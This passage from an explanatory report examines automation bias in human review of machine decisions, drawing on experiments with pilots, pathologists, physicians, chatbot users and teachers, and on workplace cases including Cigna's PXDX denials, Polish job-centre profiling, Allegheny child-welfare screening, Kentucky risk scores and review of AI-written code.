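The time it takes to check cannot excuse strong automation bias, in which the reviewer has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Once the clerk has read the bank statement, she has already used the 5 minutes. She can defend following the program only by arguing that it is more likely to be right than she is, which depends on how good her evidence is.

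Suppose the clerk reads every file from the program that gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and vaguely feels that something is off in 25 of the 50 wrong cases and 95 of the 950 right ones. When she has this feeling, the program is wrong in only 25 of 120 cases, so she is usually right to defer. Now suppose she finds a document that plainly contradicts the verdict in 45 of the wrong cases and 19 of the right ones. The program is wrong in 45 of those 64 cases. If she still defers because it is usually right, she is relying on its average record when she has better evidence about the claim in front of her.

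To know which situation she is in, the clerk needs some idea of how often her doubts turn out to be correct. She may never learn this if the office doesn't tell her what happened to the claims she questioned.

### What outsiders learn

Even a reviewer who bears the whole loss and judges the program's accuracy correctly can leave other people misinformed. If the program is 97% accurate, a clerk following the rule will confirm its verdicts without opening the files. This makes the office's letter to claimants misleading, even if she has used her time well.

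The office could avoid this without making her open more files. Her screen could let her record when she accepts a verdict without opening the file, and the office could then send those claimants a different letter.

### An experiment that could decide

*Counting the Bandages* suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the machine's error rate. An experiment could do both, using claims with known answers. Participants would know how accurate the program was and how long a check took, and would lose money for every wrong decision, so the same person would spend the time checking and bear the loss from errors. If participants checked only when the expected gain was worth the time, that would support the rational reading. If they skipped checks they knew were worthwhile, the economics of attention could not explain their behaviour.

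To find out whether any excess deference is specific to machines, the researchers would also have to give two groups the same wrong verdicts with the same stated record, telling one group that a program produced them and the other that a colleague did. Experiments already vary the label in this way, but the label alone can't show whether either group checks enough. Some claims should also show the contradicting bank statement beside the verdict, so that reading it takes almost no effort. If participants who had demonstrably understood the statement still confirmed the refusal, and did so more often when the verdict came from the program than when it came from an equally accurate colleague, they would be giving the machine a weight that neither its record nor the effort of checking could justify.

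## Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

In experiments, students, pilots, doctors and teachers have all missed a machine's errors. But a missed error doesn't by itself show that the machine misled anyone, because people also get hard cases wrong when they work alone. Experimenters therefore compare what people do when a machine gives them a wrong answer with what they do without the machine.

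### How an experiment isolates automation bias

Suppose the benefits office takes 100 old claims that it should have granted and has the program recommend refusing every one. It mixes them with other claims so that the clerks don't become suspicious. The clerks who see the program's verdicts refuse 60 of the 100, which is a false approval rate of 60%. A second group judges the same claims without the program and refuses 40, because the files are confusing. The first group would probably have made about 40 of its 60 wrong refusals anyway, so the program's verdicts account for about 20.

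An auditor can use the false approval rate, whatever its cause, to judge how reliable a clerk's approval is, but a researcher needs the difference between the two groups to tell whether the program biases the clerks.

Like the override rate, the rate at which clerks agree with the program gives neither figure. A clerk who copies the program's verdict and one who judges carefully give different answers only when that verdict is wrong, so experimenters plant errors.

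*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Some had help from an AI that was biased on images with a 40/60 split. They made more errors on those images than people who worked unaided, and almost none on the other images. The task was easy, so the AI's advice probably caused the extra errors.

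Experimenters can also record each person's own answer before showing the machine's, and then count how often someone changes a right answer to a wrong one. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation, and a positive consultation is when a correct output leads someone to fix a mistake. Asking for a first answer can affect the result, because a clerk who has just answered "grant" may be more reluctant to change her mind than she would be in her ordinary work. Leaving a few weeks between the two answers reduces this problem, but people may then change their minds for reasons unrelated to the machine.

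### Students and pilots in simulators

In the best-known early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups flying a simulated flight, one with only the flight instruments and one that also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that 80 students took part, half of them with the computer. The students with only the instruments did better overall and had a much higher response rate.

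Skitka explains in her report to NASA that because people with and without an aid faced exactly the same events, she could attribute the errors of omission to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency to be complacent. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail, a benefit that an experiment counting only those errors would have missed.

Professional pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays also made errors of omission and commission when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in 1998, so the problem is not limited to students. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. This pattern came from a post hoc analysis, and it may only mean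 that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

The pilots' accounts were also unreliable. When they described how they had reached a decision, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but which were not there. If the same is true of the clerk, she could tell an inspector in good faith that she saw regular payments on a bank statement that showed only one. Asking reviewers what they checked is therefore a poor way to find out whether they noticed an error.

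### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Goddard and colleagues proposed negative consultations as a measure of automation bias in a 2012 review of clinical decision support (software that advises health professionals). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found people accepted negative consultations at rates of 6% to 11% across several branches of medicine. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from such software makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

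Rosbach and colleagues measured the same thing in pathology. They asked 28 experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest. The researchers did not plant any errors.

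An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The first answer had been right in 38 of these and wrong in 29, so by this measure the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. But the advice also brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, often without moving them across the threshold. When the experts had unlimited time, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

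Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 changes as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all aided judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it is not a false approval rate. If the AI had put 5 of the 20 images on the wrong side of the threshold, for example, the experts would have seen 140 wrong outputs in total and changed a right answer after 27% of them. Some of the 38 changes may also be due to chance, because an expert who says 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to check how often that happens.

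To measure smaller shifts, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Reliance is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%, her reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, her estimate has also moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one, even though she moved only halfway to the AI's estimate.

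On average, the experts in the experiment moved 51% of the way towards the AI's estimates, whereas research on advice finds that people typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's estimate. This doesn't show that the experts trusted the AI too much, because moving halfway is roughly what a rational person would do with well-meant advice that is independent of her own estimate. It is more worrying that they still moved towards the AI's estimates when those were inaccurate, though by less.

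### Physicians trained to question AI

The pathologists had no special preparation for working with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference works.

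Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with errors. After statistical adjustment, the group with errors scored 14 percentage points lower, and the share of cases in which a physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct was about 18 points lower.

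These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with planted errors was probably larger. The loss occurred even though nobody told the physicians to use the AI and they had studied its weaknesses beforehand. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether their course helped.

The trial also cannot show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. The comparison group received good advice, which may have raised its scores above what physicians would achieve alone, so the benefit of that advice could account for part of the 14-point difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it.

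### Asking a chatbot for the answer

The experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) also included people who had no AI. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments used puzzles designed to make a wrong answer come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

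In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 others could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. People who had access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles.

| | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the answer, among people who consulted the chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% |
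| Solved the puzzle, among everyone with access to the chatbot | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, among people without a chatbot | 45.8% | 45.8% |

The first row gives, roughly, a correct approval rate of 93% and a false approval rate of 80%. People were more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, but they still accepted four out of five wrong answers.

People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, in many cases presumably by giving the same tempting answer, so we can't conclude that it misled its users four times out of five. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. The 14-point drop includes puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. If having it available made no difference on those puzzles, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did open it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

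Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, but their overall accuracy rose by only about 5 points, assuming the chatbot was right half the time. Among those with access, people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. An outsider may therefore learn little from a reviewer's confidence about whether she has noticed an error.

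Unlike the clerk, these people were solving a puzzle rather than checking a decision that affected someone else, and they chose when to consult the chatbot. Those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. They also had only their own reasoning to compare with the chatbot's, whereas most reviewers have documents to consult.

### What experience changes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

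*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans from 20 patients. They read every scan both with and without an AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was only a harmless variation. The table shows how accuracy changed with experience in the two experiments.

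| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right → wrong | Aneurysm-free scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The mammography figures look worse partly because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the fall of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. In the puzzle experiment, accuracy was almost 40 points lower with wrong chatbot answers than with right ones, but only 14 of those points were a loss compared with having no chatbot.

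The aneurysm experiment has the better baseline but far fewer readings. Each percentage comes from 30 ratings, and each experience group apparently had only three readers. The finding that very experienced readers were unaffected could easily fail to hold in a larger group.

Other medical studies find that experience helps. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, for instance from 5–10 years to 10–15. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents at two levels of training, using written descriptions of breast images. Training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the study included only 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

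A likely explanation is that an expert forms her own view of a scan as she looks at it, and so notices when the AI's finding differs. A novice who can't yet tell an aneurysm from a harmless variation has nothing to compare the finding with. Expertise helps less against errors of omission, when nothing prompts the expert to look. In one study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more susceptible to these errors. An experienced clerk might similarly be good at spotting a bad refusal when she opens the file, but open fewer files because she has seen so many routine ones.

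### Time pressure and workload

Hurried reviewers make more mistakes, but it is less clear that they copy the machine more often. Rosbach and colleagues set a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The experts changed a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These errors were larger with the countdown, however, missing the truth by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. The experts' average reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54. A count of errors doesn't show how far experts moved towards a wrong estimate, and with so few cases, a modest change in the count would have been hard to detect.

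In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit reduced the share of puzzles people solved without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. But it did not make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers, which they did 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

Earlier studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues also disagree: one found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, and another found that they depended less. In an emergency, someone may prefer to act on her own judgement because she has no time to interpret a machine's output. But for a clerk who can confirm every verdict by pressing a key, copying the machine is fastest.

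A countdown also simulates workload poorly. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because of a clock. We would learn little about a clerk processing her four-hundredth claim of the day from thirty people solving seven puzzles in a hurry. Most of the evidence on workload comes from the multitasking simulations that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

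### Difficult checks and good records

The difficulty of verifying an output may be one cause of automation bias, which would fit the finding that users defer more as outputs become harder to check. But the bias also occurs on easy tasks. People classified images of dark and light cells almost perfectly, except where the AI gave them biased advice.

Noticing that a machine makes errors doesn't reliably protect people from individual ones either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment with a similar task, in which about 82% of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results. Those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20% on average. Yet participants who made more errors by accepting the AI's biased advice also tended to find its suggestions more helpful.

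A run of correct outputs probably makes reviewers even less likely to suspect an error. For this reason, Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists 10 correct suggestions first, and the radiologists then followed many wrong ones. But all the radiologists saw the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give a second group some wrong suggestions at the start and see whether it caught more errors later.

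In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust (a standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average). But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

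Immediate feedback and rewards can both make people more careful. In their third experiment, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that received neither. It also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so its members were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

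Because the group received money and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with both, people followed 58% of the wrong answers, and the clerk usually has neither.

### One mistake under two labels

None of these experiments shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the stated source of a mistake. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an algorithm had. Every teacher then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

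The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic.

The harsh mark was 3 points away from the fair one. The teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points away when they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark and 1.6 points away when they believed an algorithm had. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The label made no statistically significant difference when the mark was lenient.

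The teachers thus deferred more to the algorithm, but only when it was too strict. They did so despite their doubts about it, with an average willingness to let AI grade students of about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Reviewers' stated trust in machines may therefore be a poor guide to which errors they will correct.

The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh mark makes an algorithm seem more competent, and calculate that its perceived ability accounts for nearly three-quarters of the effect. But they report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which fits poorly with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may have adjusted them to match what they had just done.

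The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they give employers little reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with computers will be better at catching a computer's mistakes.

The experiment isolates the effect of the label, but every teacher saw a suggested mark, so it can't show how much closer to 8 they would have come without one. Much of the remaining error occurred under both labels, which supports the argument that people are also misled by wrong advice from other people. The direction of the effect is the most worrying result for the benefits office, because if clerks resemble these teachers, they will be slowest to correct a program when its output is too harsh on a claimant.

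### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it would improve a decision. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call it the opposite of automation bias. A reviewer with this tendency may catch some wrong outputs, but she also overturns right ones, which lowers her correct approval rate.

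*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave an AI's predictions less weight than they deserved. The paper attributes this largely to people's overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so reviewers can apparently undervalue a machine's advice and still do less of their own work because of it.

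Rosbach and colleagues also observe that the pathologists seldom accepted suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. This reluctance can occur alongside automation bias, though the two may seem incompatible.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the clerk and the program disagreed on 140. The program was right on 95 of them and the clerk on 45. Suppose she sees the program's verdict after reaching her own, and switches to it in a random half of the disagreements. She changes about 22 right answers to wrong ones. A researcher who counts negative consultations would report this as automation bias. But she also rejects about 47 correct verdicts that would have fixed her mistakes, so a researcher who compared her with someone who always followed the program would conclude that she relied on it too little.

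Both researchers would be right about her answers. What she lacks is a way to tell which of the disagreements she should win.

### How far the results vary

Published figures for automation bias range from about 7% to 80%, but much of that range comes from researchers measuring different quantities. Rosbach and colleagues got about 7% by dividing harmful changes by all aided judgements. Shaw and Nave's 80% covers only cases where people asked to see the machine's answer and it was wrong, and it includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

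Results still differ when researchers use the same measure. In the aneurysm experiment, false findings did not change very experienced readers' ratings of healthy scans, but they cut inexperienced readers' correct ratings by 40 points. Money and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. A wrong mark on the same exercise had a different effect depending on whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

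The benefits office therefore can't apply a false approval rate from one of these experiments to its clerks. Most of the experiments also contained far more errors than a good program would make. The chatbot was wrong about half the time and the mammography suggestions 30% of the time once the errors began, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. A clerk whose program is wrong on one claim in a hundred may go for days without seeing a mistake, and may be less prepared for the next one than the participants were.

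## What reviewers do in working organisations

Employers rarely plant errors to test their staff, so workplace records mostly cover how long reviews took and how often the reviewer changed the output. Few employers find out whether those changes were right. The records are still valuable because, unlike most people in the experiments, these reviewers had real queues and managers, and their mistakes affected other people.

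### Insurance denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a system called PXDX to reject some claims. The system checks whether the patient's illness is on Cigna's list of those for which the test or treatment is acceptable. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor employed by Cigna signs the decision. A doctor signs because many states require one to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

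Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

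At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken the doctors 25,000 hours. Muney said that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors, and that before PXDX it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay a small claim than to review it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. The number of claims the system approved is also unclear, so the 300,000 denials don't give a denial rate.

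If the former employees are right, this is quasi-automation. The doctors saw no patient records and received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. There is no sign of automation bias, since a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has probably formed no opinion about any of them.

We can't tell from the speed of the process how many denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, and former employees said the company knew that many would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. The number of successful appeals would therefore be a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

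### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by their supposed employment potential. It drew the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after interviewing the person. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from most job programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

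In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from ministry figures that counsellors, who could change a profile, did so in only 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. Both figures can be true because there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor on average, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two. Many counsellors evidently knew that they could overrule the program, but very rarely did.

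Counsellors had reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for any change, and an on-screen message warned them that the system registered every one. They also had little time to find grounds for disagreeing. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

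However, the override rate leaves out much of the counsellors' influence, because they could affect the result before the program calculated it. They decided how to word each question, whether to skip it, and which fixed answer came closest to what the person had said. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the program calculated.

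Jędrzej Niklas found similar variety in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG. Many clerks left the decision to the computer, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks could try to get the profile they wanted by choosing suitable answers, and the statistics would not show this as an override.

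This influence did not make the counsellors better reviewers. If a counsellor misunderstood someone and ticked the wrong answer, the profile would match her mistaken impression and she would have no reason to question it, though an independent reviewer might have noticed the error.

The Polish system had several features of quasi-automation, especially the burden of disagreeing, but the counsellors kept some real power. Some of them may also have trusted the program too much. We can't tell from the override figures whether they did, because nobody had established which profiles were wrong. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on such systems. She found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how well staff could oversee the program in the Polish case.

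The government later decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

### Child welfare screeners with faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has scored each case from 1 to 20 based on the family's administrative records. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being placed outside the home reaches 18, the program marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation. Despite this label, a screener can still decide against investigating if a supervisor approves.

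After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how screeners responded to errors that nobody had planted. They calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the screener saw, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

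The screeners paid some attention to the program. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose differently. Among cases whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners did not simply obey the program either. They investigated 66% of the cases it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory only because of the fault. The second figure is their false approval rate. Their correct approval rate must have been somewhat above 66%, because the 66% includes the wrong labels. They could therefore tell right labels from wrong ones, but only modestly well.

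The reviewers did better when the fault made a score too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whether the screen showed a high or low score. They showed much less sign of correcting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

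A screener could behave like this without realising that a score was wrong. The cases with scores that were too low were more serious, and she could have learned that from the call or the records. It makes no difference to the child whether she detected the program's mistake or reached a better answer another way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from what the program would have calculated with the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to what will happen to a child, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. But the later investigations offer some independent support for the screeners' decisions. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted the family for services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody has the same information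 about the cases that screeners turned away.

The screeners rejected about a third of the mandatory labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval, so their review was not quasi-automation. Automation bias may explain why they followed some of the wrong labels, but the number is unknown because there is no baseline of decisions made without the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the screeners had access to the administrative records, which still held the correct information, and time to inspect them. The program also gave them a number without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the wrong data, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records. Because the analysis was retrospective, it can't separate the effects of these conditions.

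The screeners also had the advantage of having learned to judge reports before the program existed, so they already knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after its launch would do as well. The county could find out by comparing how often the two groups follow faulty scores in similar cases.

### Judges who set the score aside

Judges in many American courts receive a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Reformers hoped the scores would lead judges to jail fewer people without endangering the public. But the judge usually makes the final decision, and according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), some judges follow the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely.

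In Kentucky, more than half of the initial benefit of using risk scores had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, had to justify and record every disagreement with the machine's output.

Judges' freedom to override the program did not necessarily improve their decisions. A 2019 study, also cited by The Intercept, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash bail when the defendant was Black. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges interpreted the same label as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. If so, some overrides reflected the judges' own bias rather than correcting the program.

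It is hard to know which overrides were right. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have returned to court. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson also found that people were arguing about risk scores with "virtually no evidence" of how their use affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities.

The Kentucky judges drifted away from the scores, which is the opposite of what automation bias would produce, and their record doesn't suggest quasi-automation. The drift may be algorithm aversion, or the judges may have been weighing things the score left out. Some may also have had other reasons to use or ignore it. Judges interviewed in four large criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions that eased pressures such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Outsiders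 may then believe that the program influenced a decision the judge had already made.

### Information, authority and incentives

The reviewers in these four cases worked under very different conditions.

| Reviewers | Information beyond the output | Cost of disagreeing | How often they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | None, according to former staff | Slower work, on a monthly scorecard | Unknown |
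| Polish counsellors | A short interview and the person's records | A written reason and a logged change | 0.58% of profiles |
| Allegheny screeners | The call and the full records | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores | About 34% of mandatory labels |
| Kentucky judges | The rest of the defendant's case | No formal penalty | Often, but no overall rate |

The disagreement rates are not directly comparable, since Allegheny's covers only the cases with the highest risk scores. The four examples also differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most. They do suggest that reviewers need time and a practical way to disagree as well as information, because the Polish counsellors had met the people they were classifying and still almost never changed a profile. Kentucky's judges had ample authority but seem to have used it inconsistently.

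Allegheny also made disagreement harder. Its obstacle may have deterred people less than Poland's because the screener could discuss the case with a supervisor who might agree, while the Polish counsellor left a written record that the ministry could inspect later. For the benefits office, this suggests sending a disputed verdict to a colleague instead of only asking the clerk to justify the disagreement in writing.

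### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies have long asked programmers to check each other's work. Before a change is merged into the company's code, a programmer submits it as a pull request, and a colleague reads it and comments, asks for corrections or approves it. AI can now write these changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI in its own labels.

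The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
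| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. These figures measure attention imperfectly, because a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and a comment may concern only the name of a variable. But reviewers probably did not read twice as many pull requests, many of them longer, with the same care.

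The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the share was still 11% in early 2025, the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold, because the total also tripled. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This openly automated the decision, so it isn't quasi-automation unless someone tells customers or auditors that a person checked those changes.

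He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, reviewers were about as likely to review the AI-written ones, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. This is some evidence against automation bias, because reviewers did not seem to accept AI's work with less scrutiny than a colleague's. The comparison is not conclusive, since the company chose which changes to label as AI-written and those changes may have differed in other ways.

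The study by He and colleagues mainly documents a fast process that was outgrowing its reviewers' capacity. The reviewers could still reject a change, so the silent approvals alone don't amount to quasi-automation. The approvals could become quasi-automation if the number of pull requests keeps growing and reviewers no longer have time to read what they approve.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

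The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that end up in the code) fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The revert rate (the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. A manager might conclude that people were reviewing as well as before, or that the reviews they no longer did had been unnecessary.

The merge rate is a poor guide to either question. A high merge rate, like a low override rate, can result from either careless or careful review. If a reviewer finds a mistake and the author corrects it, the pull request still merges, so the merge rate doesn't reflect her contribution.

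Reverts are more informative because they happen after review, when a fault has had a chance to cause trouble. But they depend on how many faults authors make, how many reviewers miss, and how many of the missed faults somebody later notices and chooses to undo. Suppose at first 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers stop 6 of them. Later only 5 are faulty, but reviewers stop just 1. In both periods 4 faulty changes get through. If the company reverts half of them, it records 2 reverts per 100 changes each time, even though the reviewers' false approval rate has doubled from 40% to 80%.

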